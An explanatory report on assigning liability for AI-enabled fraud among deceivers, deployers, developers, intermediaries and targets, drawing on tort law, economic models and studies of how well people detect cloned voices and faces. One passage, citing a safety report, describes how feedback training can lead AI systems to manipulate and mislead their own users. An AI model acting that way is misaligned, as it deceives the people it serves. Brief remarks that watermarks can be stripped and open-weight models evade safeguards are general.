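# Who Should Bear Responsibility for AI-Enabled Deception: Users, Deployers or Developers

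## Who is involved when AI is used to deceive

AI-enabled deception is the use of an artificial intelligence system to make a person believe something false. Most of these systems are generative models, which produce text, images, video or speech on request. Typical uses include a cloned voice on the telephone, a video of a celebrity praising a worthless investment, and a long online romance written by a chatbot. When such a scheme works, the victim bears the loss by default, since the scammer has usually vanished with the money. Courts and legislatures can shift that loss, or the duty to prevent it, to the business that offered the AI tool, the company that trained the model inside it, the telephone company or the bank. How far they should do so is still debated in many countries, and the answer depends first on what each party did.

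### Deception with and without a deceiver

Deceiving someone means causing them to believe something false, either knowingly or by designing something that will cause the belief. Passing on an honest mistake is not deception. AI complicates this definition because a machine may produce the false statement, and the people behind the machine may have wanted it, tolerated it or known nothing about it.

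In the simplest case, a person uses AI to deceive someone else, as when a scammer uses a cloned voice. A business's AI system can also mislead its customers. A shop's chatbot might say that a discount ends tonight when it does not, or describe a refund policy that the shop does not have. Whether that is deception or error depends on what the business knew and how it set the system up. Sometimes a system misleads its own user without anyone intending it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen. Developers train models on users' feedback, and that training may reward a model for manipulating the people who give it. On a strict reading, there is no deceiver in this case, and the legal problem looks more like that of a faulty product.

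The main subject here is the person who uses AI to deceive someone else. Responsibility is hardest to assign in these cases because the wrongdoer and the toolmaker are different people, and the victim has usually never dealt with the toolmaker.

### The parties

The word "user" is ambiguous. A scammer who clones a voice is the user of the cloning tool, but the victim may also be a user, for example of an AI assistant that screens calls, or may never have used an AI product. "Users should take responsibility" can therefore mean that the state should pursue scammers or that victims should have been more careful, which are very different policies. It is clearer to call whoever uses an AI system to deceive someone else the *deceiver*, and whoever the deception is aimed at the *target*. *Vigilance* is the target's own effort to notice or check for deception.

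The *developer* is the company that trains or builds the AI model or system (the European Union's AI Act calls it the "provider"). The *deployer* is the business that uses the system or offers it to others. Both can build in *safeguards*, features that make deceptive use harder, rarer or easier to trace. An *intermediary*, such as a social network, carries or hosts what other people post or send.

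One company can fill several of these roles. Meta trains AI models, offers the public an assistant that runs on them, and owns Facebook and Instagram, where people post what they have made. A rule written for one role may fit the same company badly in another. For example, a law that protects a network from liability for its members' posts was not obviously meant to cover images that the network's own model generates.

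### A cloned voice and $20,000

An example helps to distinguish the parties. A man living abroad finds a video that a student has posted of himself. The man uploads a short clip of the student's speech to a voice-cloning website and types a script saying that there has been a crash, somebody is hurt, and a lawyer needs $20,000 today. The website did not train its speech model but rents access to it from another company. The man plays the resulting audio to the student's mother over an internet telephone line. She recognises the voice, panics, and sends the money by bank transfer to an account that is empty by evening.

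The story is invented but ordinary. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes such calls as "distress" scams. The sum is also ordinary, given that the average loss per complaint in 2025 was $20,699 across all internet crime.

*Consumer Protection* (Bagdoyan, 2026), testimony for the US Government Accountability Office, divides a scam into contact, engagement and a request for payment. AI adds an earlier step, making the fake, and the developer has the first chance to hinder it. The developer could rent its model only to businesses it has vetted, require them to check that speakers consent, or have the model embed a watermark, a machine-readable signal that marks the audio as synthetic. Bengio and colleagues discuss restricted access, filters and watermarks as available measures, but warn that skilled people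 can remove watermarks. They add that malicious actors can get around such measures when a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run it privately. If the man had run such a model privately, he would have bypassed the website and its checks.

The website had the recording, the script and presumably a means of payment. It could have required the speaker to read out a new sentence, blocked a script about a crash and an urgent lawyer, or kept records that police could use to trace the clip to an account.

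The next party in the example is the carrier that transmitted the call. It could have refused traffic from a source with a bad record, though it would not have known what the caller was saying. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the US Federal Trade Commission's testimony to Congress, describes how the agency works with other authorities and an industry group to trace illegal calls back to the internet telephone companies that let them into the American network. The FTC sent warning letters to more than 30 of those companies.

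Once the mother had picked up, only her vigilance could have stopped the deception. She could have hung up and rung her son, or asked for a password agreed in advance. That is a lot to expect of a frightened parent, and people are poor at telling a cloned voice from a real one.

Her bank could then have delayed the unusual transfer and asked what it was for, and the receiving bank could have questioned an account that took in $20,000 and was emptied the same day. Payments are a natural place to look, since Americans reported losing more through bank payments in 2025 than through any other payment method, according to the FTC. Some of the money might have been saved even after the transfer, because the FBI has a team that tries to recover such money when victims complain quickly.

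Nobody in this chain knew all the facts. The developer knew what its model could do but nothing about this call. The website had the text but didn't know whose voice it was copying. The carrier knew the call's route, and the banks knew the amount and the two account numbers. Only the mother heard the lie, and she had no way to find out where it came from.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses two ideas that are easy to confuse here. A "responsibility gap", a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined in 2004, arises when a machine acts in ways its maker could not foresee, so that blaming the maker seems unfair and nobody else is left to blame. The "many hands" problem, from business ethics, arises when so many people contributed to a bad outcome that no individual is clearly responsible. The voice scam involves many hands, but it leaves no responsibility gap in Matthias's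 sense because the man intended every part of it. The practical difficulty is that he is out of reach and everyone within reach supplied only a piece.

### Four kinds of legal responsibility

The mother might sue the website for *negligence*, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. She would have to prove what precautions a careful voice-cloning business takes, that this one failed to take them, and that the missing precaution would have stopped this man. The website could dispute each point, especially the last, because he might have used another site instead.

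Under *strict liability*, the website would be liable even if it had behaved sensibly. She would have to prove only that the tool produced the voice and that the voice caused her loss. Few rules go that far. Product liability, the most similar, generally also requires a defect in the product.

Under a *regulatory duty*, a statute or an agency sets out in advance what businesses must or must not do, and the regulator can act on a breach without waiting for a victim to sue. In 2025 Paddle, a British payment processor, agreed to pay $5 million to settle FTC allegations that it had given tech-support scammers in Cyprus access to the American card system without crucial safeguards. The agency's reasons for pursuing a processor apply equally to AI tools. Gathering evidence and enforcing judgments abroad is slow and expensive, and the threat of a civil suit does not always deter people already willing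 to commit crimes. The FTC has therefore made it a top priority to pursue American companies that unlawfully facilitate foreign schemes.

*Criminal liability* means prosecution and punishment by the state, normally on proof beyond reasonable doubt that the accused had a guilty mind. The man in the example is plainly guilty of fraud, but the liability of those who helped him is less clear. In English law, as Krook describes it, an accessory must have encouraged or assisted the crime and intended to do so. Very little encouragement is needed. In *R v Gianetto* (1997), the court thought it would be enough for a husband to answer "oh goody" to someone who said they planned to kill his wife. The intention requirement protects the toolmaker, because the website assisted the man but its makers did not intend to help anyone commit fraud.

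The same requirement can protect the couriers some scammers send to collect cash or gold from victims' homes, since a courier may believe the errand is honest. Krook worries most that an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal with little supervision, could hire such people through online labour platforms. Neither the courier nor the software would then have a guilty mind, and the person who instructed the agent might be anonymous. Krook proposes new offences, including one for knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards and strict liability offences for developers in cases of public harm. Strict liability is harsher in criminal law than in a suit for damages, because it allows the state to convict without proving a guilty mind.

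Several of these forms of responsibility can apply to one event, and they serve different purposes. If the bank refunds the mother, she gets her $20,000 back, but the website operates as before and the man calls someone else. If a regulator instead makes the website verify consent, the next parent may be spared, but this mother has still lost her money. Compensating a victim also helps prevent the next case only when the party that pays can do something about the next attempt and finds that cheaper than paying again.

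Public enforcement recovers far less money than victims lose. The FTC obtained a little over $1.8 billion in redress for consumers in fiscal year 2025, while consumers reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in calendar year 2025. The redress figure also covers unfair business practices other than scams.

### How much AI-enabled fraud there is

The most detailed official count comes from the FBI, which in 2025 received 22,364 complaints that it labelled "AI Related", with losses of $893 million. These made up about 2 per cent of all complaints to its internet crime centre and 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion in total losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Distress scams like the one in the example accounted for only a little over $5 million, but this report uses the example because it involves every party. People aged 60 and over reported about $352 million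 of the AI-related losses.

The label means only that the complaint mentions AI. A complaint about a sham fund that advertised its AI trading software would qualify, even if the fraudsters had used no AI. The label probably misses more cases than it wrongly includes, because victims who never suspected that a voice or message was synthetic have no reason to mention AI. The FBI says the gap between the $632 million and the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams overall demonstrates that many victims do not realise AI may be involved. The gap does not demonstrate this, since it would also appear if most investment scammers did not use AI. The figures do not show a trend yet either, as the bureau's tables for older complainants have no AI entries for 2023 or 2024 because it did not record the category in those years.

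Reports of AI-enabled fraud in Britain have risen from a very low base. The City of London Police reports that cases in which victims identified AI as a factor rose from 193 in 2024–25 to 956 in 2025–26, and the associated losses from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Some of that rise may reflect growing awareness among victims. The London Assembly's *The impact of AI on online fraud in London* (2026) cites a national crime survey that found more than 4 million incidents of fraud in England and Wales in the year to September 2025. There was therefore fewer than one AI report for every 4,000 frauds, a ratio that surely reflects what victims can recognise and bother to report more than what fraudsters use.

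Underreporting affects all fraud statistics, with or without AI. According to Bagdoyan, the US Department of Justice estimated in 2015 that 15 per cent of fraud victims report to law enforcement. A study cited by the FTC found that only 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Allowing for underreporting, the FTC estimates that fraud cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, compared with about $12 billion reported. Bagdoyan found no single government-wide estimate of scam losses and no common federal definition of a scam.

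The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts losses from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion in 2025. Both this figure and the federation's total for all online crime are about seven times the corresponding FBI figures. The estimate therefore seems to correct for victims who don't report the crime, but not for those who report it without knowing that AI was involved.

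The most serious omission for deciding who should be responsible is that the FBI does not sort AI-related complaints by the tool that made the fake or the underlying model. It sorts them only by type of crime, by loss and, in part, by age. The official figures therefore do not yet show how much of the $893 million involved hosted services, whose operators could have refused the job, and how much involved software running on the deceiver's own machine. Bengio and colleagues report that tracing synthetic content to the person who made it is difficult, especially when that person used an open-weight model.

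## How the placing of liability changes what each party does

The rule that decides who pays for a deception also affects how many deceptions take place. A voice-cloning website has little reason to check whose voices its customers upload unless it expects to pay for their frauds. Economists and lawyers have studied this effect since the 1960s, mostly with road accidents, explosions and faulty goods in mind. They usually judge a rule by adding the losses that still occur to the money people spend on avoiding them. The rule with the lowest total allows some fraud, because stopping the last few cases would cost more than the losses they cause.

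The measure leaves out some things that matter to victims. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) grants that people care about corrective justice, the idea that wrongdoers should compensate those they harm, but he mostly excludes it from the analysis and leaves the distribution of income to the tax system. Neither choice is very satisfying when the victim is a pensioner who has lost her savings. The theory is still useful for predicting how each party would react to a rule.

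### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American law professor Guido Calabresi proposed placing a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have avoided it at the lowest cost. That party will then take the precaution out of self-interest, without a regulator's order. Coleman's *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* calls Calabresi's book the most important work on tort theory (the theory of civil wrongs) in fifty years.

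In a voice scam the cheapest avoider is the scammer, who could choose not to make the call. If he is beyond the court's reach, the court must choose among the remaining parties, and it will rarely know what each would have had to spend to prevent the loss. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed that the court ask which party was in the better position to weigh the costs and benefits of a precaution and act on the result, rather than weigh them itself, and leave the loss with that party. The website, which knows what checks exist and what they cost, is a better candidate than a parent who has never heard of it.

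Which party can prevent deception at the lowest cost depends on how the AI is used. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* (2024) argues that when a broker or investment adviser breaks securities law with the help of a generic AI model, the firm is far more likely than the model's developer to be the one that could have prevented the violation at lower cost. That seems right for a registered firm with assets and a licence to lose, but it does not apply to an anonymous caller who has neither.

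### The Hand formula and the right amount of care

Under a negligence rule, a court has to decide how much care was enough. Courts usually start from a formula set out by the American judge Learned Hand, under which omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of harm without it multiplied by the size of the loss. For example, omitting a $10 check would be negligent if the check would remove a 1 per cent chance of a $20,000 loss, which is an expected loss of $200.

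The careless party in that case was the one who suffered the loss. The barge, the *Anna C*, broke loose in New York harbour in January 1944, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with a cargo of flour. Her attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been on board, he could have called two nearby tugs, whose pumps could have kept her afloat. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, therefore let the barge's owner recover only two thirds of the damage from the sinking. A court could apply the same test to a parent who sent $20,000 without ringing her son back.

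Shavell turns the test into a choice of the best amount of care. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the loss if one happens. The best x minimises x + p(x)L. In his example the possible loss is 100. With no care the probability is 15 per cent, so the total cost is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10 per cent, for a total of 13, the lowest of the three. High care costs 6 and lowers it only to 8 per cent, for a total of 14.

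Moderate care is best. Moving from moderate to high care costs 3 and reduces the expected loss by only 2. A court applying the Hand formula hastily might still demand high care, because its total cost of 6 is well below the original expected loss of 15. The court has to compare the cost of each extra precaution with the loss that precaution would prevent. In a case against an AI developer, that means asking how much more loss one extra filter would have prevented, given the filters already in place.

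An injurer under strict liability pays for its care and for every loss. Its total cost is 15, 13 or 14, depending on how much care it takes, so it chooses moderate care, which has the lowest total at 13. Under negligence, if courts require moderate care, an injurer that takes it pays 3 for that care and nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it again chooses moderate care. The two rules produce the same precautions in this simple case, but under negligence the victims bear the remaining losses.

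### When victims can take care too

Shavell extends the sum to two parties by adding the victim's care, y. The aim is then to minimise x + y + p(x,y)L. In his second example, the total cost is 15 if nobody takes care, 14 if only the victim does, 13 if only the injurer does and 11 if both do. Under strict liability alone, the total is 13, because victims who expect full compensation have no reason to be careful.

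Courts can restore victims' incentive to take care by refusing compensation to those who were careless, a defence called contributory negligence. An ordinary negligence rule also gives victims a reason to take care, because injurers will take due care to escape liability, leaving victims to bear the loss. Shavell notes that careless victims are less of a worry where money cannot repair the whole harm. Even with a refund, for example, the mother in the voice scam would still have spent an hour believing her son was in trouble.

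People choose how much of a risky activity to engage in, which Shavell calls the level of activity, as well as what precautions to take. Under negligence, careful drivers don't pay for the accidents they still have, so they drive more than they would if they had to account for the harm. For a voice-cloning company, the level of activity is how widely it offers the tool. Under negligence, a company that had installed every check a court would require could open the service to anonymous free users at no legal risk. Under strict liability, it would have to weigh the value of those users against the frauds they would bring.

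No liability rule leads both sides to limit their activity to the right level, because each would have to bear the whole loss, and compensation only moves the loss from one to the other. Shavell advises controlling whichever activity matters more, and he would not restrict the ordinary activities of life for the sake of more dangerous ones. In a voice scam, the target's activity is answering the telephone, so this reasoning favours strict liability for the toolmaker, at least where the tool stays dangerous after reasonable checks.

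### Care that courts cannot observe

A negligence rule encourages only the care that a court can assess. Shavell's example is how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror, which no court can establish afterwards. Similarly, a court can find out whether a voice-cloning website required a recording of the speaker's consent, but it would struggle to judge how hard the developer's staff tried to defeat their own filters before release. A firm that fears only negligence suits may therefore spend money on the safeguards a court can see and skimp on the rest. Strict liability removes that incentive because the firm pays for the harm regardless of how much of its care a court can assess.

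Part of this advantage disappears once the victim's care matters too. To decide whether a parent was careless, the court must work out what she should have done, which depends on what the company should have done. But the court still does not need to know what the company actually did.

AI companies may also influence the evidence. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, points out that developers of medical AI can design both the medical advice and the record later used to judge their liability. A voice-cloning service could similarly keep thorough logs of the checks it ran and poor logs of the warnings it ignored. A regulator could respond by specifying what the service must log. Strict liability would not solve the problem by itself, because the victim would still have to show which tool made the voice.

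### Wrongdoers who cannot pay

Liability deters people by making them fear having to pay, so it fails with those who have no money or whom no court can reach. Lawyers call such people *judgment-proof*. An injurer with wealth w can lose at most w, so it minimises the cost of care plus its expected payment, x + p(x) × min(L, w). In Shavell's first example, the injurer can cause a loss of 100. If it owns only 50, its expected payment without care is 15 per cent of 50, or 7.5. With moderate care it spends 3 and expects to pay 5, a total of 8. It therefore takes no care, although moderate care would save society 2. It would choose moderate care over none only if it owned more than 60.

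*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence of this effect in studies of environmental liability. Compulsory insurance can reduce the effect, because an insurer that prices by risk makes the firm pay in advance for losses it could not cover later. The law has to compel the purchase, since firms have little reason to insure against debts that creditors could not collect. Insurance might therefore help with a small voice-cloning start-up, but not with the man who makes the scam calls, since he intends the harm and will not buy a policy.

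This is the usual reason for turning to someone who could have stopped him. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, analysed the liability of private parties, such as accountants and lawyers, who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. He thought such liability likely to succeed only under four conditions:

- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties do not deter the wrongdoer.
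- The gatekeeper lacks sufficient reasons of its own to prevent it.
- The gatekeeper can prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers him.
- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

Voice scams are serious, and a scammer abroad has little to fear from a lawsuit. A voice-cloning website has little incentive to stop him, because it earns the same fee from him as from an audiobook producer. The website's main difficulty is that it can't reliably prevent the scam, since he can switch to another tool. Asking the person whose voice is being cloned to read out a sentence is a cheap check, but telling a fraudulent script from a scene in a radio play is expensive.

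In *Holding Platforms Liable*, Hua and Spier (2024) formally model part of this reasoning. Their platform connects users with businesses, some of them harmful, and it can raise its price or pay to detect and block the harmful ones. If harmful businesses can pay for all the damage they do, platform liability is unnecessary. If they are judgment-proof, liability gives the platform a reason to act. A higher price drives harmful businesses away only when they value access less than harmless ones do. A more expensive subscription will hardly deter a scammer who hopes to make $20,000 from one call, so providers of AI tools would have to rely mainly on detection.

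Zennyo (2023), in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?*, is more cautious about online marketplaces, where compulsory platform liability can leave consumers better or worse off. Liability is less likely to help when the sellers are judgment-proof, but the gains increase when the platform can invest in screening them. Both models therefore suggest asking what an intermediary could do about harmful customers before holding it liable for them.

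### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that deceivers use a voice model in 1,000 attempted scams a year, 5 per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the target $20,000. The 50 successful scams cause a yearly loss of $1,000,000. The developer could run a check that costs $200,000 and blocks 60 per cent of attempts. The deployer could spend $150,000 on a check that stops 30 per cent of the attempts that reach it. Vigilance by the targets would cost them a combined $250,000 in time and trouble and stop 10 per cent of the remaining attempts. As in Shavell's model, the aim is to minimise the total cost of precautions and expected losses, but here with a third party added.

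| Who takes care | Cost of care | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Developer | $200,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Deployer | $150,000 | $700,000 | $850,000 |
| Targets | $250,000 | $900,000 | $1,150,000 |
| Developer and deployer | $350,000 | $280,000 | $630,000 |
| Developer and targets | $450,000 | $360,000 | $810,000 |
| Deployer and targets | $400,000 | $630,000 | $1,030,000 |
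| All three | $600,000 | $252,000 | $852,000 |

The developer's check alone gives the lowest total cost. If the developer did nothing, the deployer's check would be worthwhile because it would cost $150,000 and save $300,000. Once the developer has acted, the deployer's check saves only $120,000, which is less than it costs. A court that examined the deployer's conduct in isolation could still find the deployer negligent for omitting the check, even though adding it would leave society worse off.

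The developer's check still leaves a loss of $400,000. Strict liability would make the developer bear it, and negligence would leave it with the targets. Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016) observe in *Sharing Residual Liability* that tort law has traditionally placed such residual losses entirely on one side or the other, and they reconsider whether the parties should share them.

All this assumes that blocked deceivers give up. The developer's check prevents 30 successful scams, worth $600,000. If 20 of those scams succeed anyway with another tool, the saving falls to $200,000, which is what the check costs. If more than two thirds succeed elsewhere, the check costs more than it saves. The deployer's check prevents only 15 scams and loses money if more than half of them succeed elsewhere. If displacement is that high, a better safeguard may be one that scammers cannot avoid by changing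 tools, such as a check at the target's bank.

Other changes shift responsibility towards the deployer. It might catch more than 30 per cent of scams if its staff could see the scripts. If it catches more than 37.5 per cent, it is worthwhile for both the developer and the deployer to run checks. If it catches more than two thirds, the deployer should act alone, because too few scams get past it to justify spending $200,000 on the developer's check. The deployer is also the best party to act if the true cost of the developer's check is more than $450,000, for instance because the check turns away many honest customers.

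Even the targets can be the right party to bear the loss. If ringing the relative back cost them $30,000 in total and stopped 80 per cent of the scams, that alone would reduce the total to $230,000, and neither company's check would be worth adding. But frightened people would have to remember to ring back, even in genuine emergencies.

### Bargains between developers and deployers

Dividing the loss equally can leave no party with enough reason to act. If the developer, the deployer and the targets each bear a third of the loss in the example, the developer's check saves it $200,000 but also costs it $200,000, so it gains nothing by running the check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from Shavell's earlier work that where several parties can each reduce the harm, a rule that spares any of them from the loss encourages that party to invest too little in prevention.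 The equal split shows that a party bearing part of the loss may also invest too little.

Under an equal split, a contract could still give the developer a reason to run its check. The deployer would also save $200,000 if the developer ran it, so the deployer should be willing to pay a higher fee for a safer model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies this kind of bargain between one developer and several competing businesses that rent its model. Both sides contribute to safety training, which reduces accidents and so lowers each business's cost per unit of output. The developer's share of the training benefits every business, but the developer receives only part of that gain in fees, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole.

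Tsoy finds that moving existing liability from the businesses to the developer does not affect safety, because the developer just charges higher fees. Adding new liability has two opposing effects. It makes accidents more expensive, which encourages investment in safety, but it also lowers profits, which discourages that investment. The first effect is stronger if training can remove most of the accidents.

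The penalty b comes from costs that the businesses themselves bear. If a voice-cloning website loses nothing when its tool deceives a stranger, b is zero for that harm, and neither the website nor the developer has a reason to invest in preventing it. Contracts can spread the cost of the harm only once somebody in the chain is liable for it. Even then, they cannot do so if the website is judgment-proof or if it downloaded an open-weight model and pays no fee.

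Rules aimed only at the deployer may reduce safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a system to some level of safety and a specialist firm that then improves it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of final safety earns the two firms 4, which they share equally, and that each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each firm adds 1, and the product's safety reaches 2. If a regulator then requires the specialist to bring the product to at least 1.8, the developer can add nothing, because the specialist must make up the difference. The developer's profit rises from 3 to 3.6, the specialist's falls from 3 to 0.36, and the product's safety falls from 2 to 1.8.

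Laufer and colleagues find that suitable minimum standards for both firms prevent this backfiring and can benefit both. Tsoy's model produces no such backfiring, which Tsoy attributes to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The risk is therefore worth checking for when drafting a rule, but it is not a general argument against regulating deployers. Laufer adds in Fast Company Middle East that the model does not show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes.

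Businesses that use AI honestly but carelessly pose a different problem. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) compares liability for the developer with liability for the professional who relies on the system's output. Professional liability creates the right incentive to check the output, while developer liability gives the developer a reason to improve accuracy, which customers cannot observe. In the model, professional liability is preferable only where it leads to checking that is needed. As systems become more accurate, checking matters less and the case for developer liability becomes stronger. This analysis fits a shop whose chatbot invents a refund policy, but not a scammer, who checks the output only to make sure that it will deceive.

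### Objections to the economic approach

The economist Mario Rizzo doubted that courts could do these sums. According to *The Economics of Strict Liability*, he argued that technological change and the lack of any objective measure of social cost make efficiency an impossible goal for tort law, and that courts should prefer strict liability because it spares them from identifying the cheaper cost avoider. AI fits his argument well, since a safeguard that was impossible last year may be standard next year. But a legislature that adopts strict liability must still choose whether to place it on the developer or the deployer. Relative costs are a sensible basis for that choice, and a rough ranking is enough. In the worked example, the developer's check would still be the best choice if it cost twice as much.

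Uncertainty can also make companies too careful. Shavell notes that if courts make mistakes about care, a party may take more care than the law requires to avoid being wrongly found negligent. An AI company might refuse to write any script that mentions both money and a relative. Published standards would reduce this risk, particularly if companies that met them were protected from lawsuits.

Extra care does not always reduce harm by a matching amount. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for flaws. Greater liability makes the bank repair more, but the attacker expects the repairs and hurries. The additional spending can then exceed the harm it prevents, so partial liability may be better than full liability. Gans also finds that full liability can become the best rule again if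 the bank has a long enough period of early access to the AI. Scammers who race to use a new voice model before banks and telephone companies adapt could create a similar problem.

The most persuasive objection concerns benefits that the developer does not capture. An honest customer may value a cloned voice far more than the subscription price, for example because illness has taken their own. If a strict check turns that customer away, the developer loses only the subscription fee. Suppose the check in the worked example cost honest customers $450,000 on top of the developer's $200,000. The check would then raise the total cost to society from $1,000,000 to $1,050,000. A developer liable for every loss would still install it, because its own bill would fall from $1,000,000 to $600,000.

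Hua and Spier similarly conclude that the best level of liability for a platform may be lower than the harm the wrongdoer does not pay for, since a platform that ignores part of its customers' benefits may block too many customers. But reducing liability is imprecise. In the example, a developer that bore less than a third of the loss would not install the check even if it inconvenienced nobody. A negligence rule can be more precise if courts count honest customers' losses as part of the burden in Hand's formula. The developer would then not be liable for omitting a check that does more harm than good, but would be liable for omitting a cheap one that honest customers would barely notice.

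## How well people detect AI-generated deception

The worked example assumed that careful targets could stop one scam in ten. Whether that is realistic depends partly on how often people can tell fake from real, which researchers have measured in dozens of experiments. The results bear on whether it makes sense to leave losses with targets, and on how much care a court could fairly expect from targets when a defendant accuses them of carelessness.

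### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

In most of the experiments, participants look at or listen to a series of items, usually half of them fake, and label each one real or fake. The *hit rate* is the share of fakes they label fake, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of genuine items they label fake. The hit rate means little by itself, because someone who labelled everything fake would score 100 per cent.

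Two experiments in *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) show why the share of fakes people catch has to be compared with the share of real items they wrongly flag. In one, 1,901 students watched ten-second videos, half of them with manipulated faces. They caught 50 per cent of the fakes and flagged 25 per cent of the real videos, so two-thirds of the videos they flagged were fake, compared with the half expected from guessing. In the other, 2,203 students rated still faces, half of them made with StyleGAN2, an image generator from 2020. They caught 31 per cent of the fakes and flagged 33 per cent of the real faces, so a face they flagged was about as likely to be real as fake.

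Researchers often combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means performance no better than guessing. Someone with a d′ of 1 and no bias towards either answer gets about 69 per cent right on a test in which half the items are fake. The students' rates give a d′ of about 0.67 for the videos and just below zero for the faces. The measure separates ability from suspicion. A listener who merely becomes more suspicious catches more fakes but also flags more genuine voices, which leaves d′ unchanged.

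### Voices

In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) tested 529 people on English and Mandarin speech from VITS, a model published in 2021. Participants who heard one clip at a time got 70 per cent right. Others heard a real and a synthetic version of the same sentence and identified the fake 86 per cent of the time, but people answering a telephone call don't have a real version for comparison.

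Voices cloned with commercial tools are harder to detect. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with a product from ElevenLabs, whose software produced a robocall imitating President Biden in January 2024. When 300 listeners judged single clips, they correctly identified 61 per cent of the clones as fake and 67 per cent of the real voices as real.

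Another 304 listeners heard two clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not mention that some voices might be synthetic. Listeners judged a cloned voice and the original to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time, although they rarely confused two real people with similar voices. This test is the closest to the scam on the student's mother, because the caller needs her to believe she is hearing her son and she has no reason to wonder whether the voice is synthetic.

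Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, also used ElevenLabs clones and found even poorer detection. Their 172 participants, aged 18 to 30, heard each clip once and got 54 per cent right, with an average d′ of 0.20. The material may explain part of the difference, because all of these speakers read from a set text, and Barrington and colleagues found that listeners judged unscripted speech more accurately.

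*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), the largest study of voices, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online game. The clips came from 138 speech systems, old and new. Players were right 69 per cent of the time overall, but they caught only 61 per cent of the fakes from commercial services, compared with 75 per cent or more for some older designs.

Müller and Choong compared these results with those of a similar game from 2021. The share of fakes that players caught barely changed, from 72.9 to 71.2 per cent, but the share of real clips they accepted fell from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent. They conclude that people hear the signs of synthesis as well as before and have simply become more suspicious of real speech. Their figures suggest that players also did worse at telling real clips from fake ones, since greater suspicion alone would have led them to catch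 more fakes. Players caught a slightly smaller share, and d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, fell from about 1.21 to 0.92. Part of that fall may come from the clips, since the later game used newer recordings and many more speech systems.

Very few experiments use the words of an actual scam. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues wrote openings for calls about bank fraud, unpaid tax and prizes for *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026). Their 22 participants heard 16 clips, half from the speech service Play.ht and half from two men reading the same scripts, and labelled only 37.5 per cent correctly. That is below chance, but it is weak evidence because the study had so few participants and voices. The scripts also told the men where to hesitate and say "um", which may have made them sound artificial. *Can You Tell It's AI?* reports a d′ of about zero, although 37.5 per cent accuracy on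 a half-fake test implies a negative value.

Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, also report detection below chance. They asked 47 listeners to mark the parts of a recording that sounded synthetic. This is a stricter test than asking for one verdict on the whole recording, because each unmarked fifth of a second of synthetic speech counted as a miss. A listener who rightly suspected a recording but marked only its oddest moments would still have scored badly.

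### Faces and video

*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that newer image generators do not necessarily fool more people. The study tested 524 people on faces from five generators, with each person seeing fakes from only one. Before any training, participants judging single images were right about 57 per cent of the time when the fakes came from the older StyleGAN2. Accuracy was between 75 and 82 per cent for images that ChatGPT made with GPT-5 in 2025, and almost 90 per cent for Stable Diffusion 3.5, a model from 2024. Participants noticed that the newer images often looked too polished.

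That result is less reassuring because Guo and colleagues used the images as they came out of the generators, whereas a deceiver can make twenty and keep the best. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) ran each prompt several times in Midjourney v7 and chose the most realistic portraits. The 165 people who tried his test averaged 54 per cent. Accuracy on individual images ranged from 26 to 87 per cent, so one overall figure for "AI images" hides large differences between them.

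People do better with videos of public figures. Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, showed four clips, with sound, to each of 195 people aged 21 to 40. The participants judged 76 per cent of the clips correctly. The study used only ten fakes, taken from YouTube and similar public sources. Their age is uncertain, and some may have been easier to spot than a video that a well-equipped scammer would make today.

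### Whether people do better than chance

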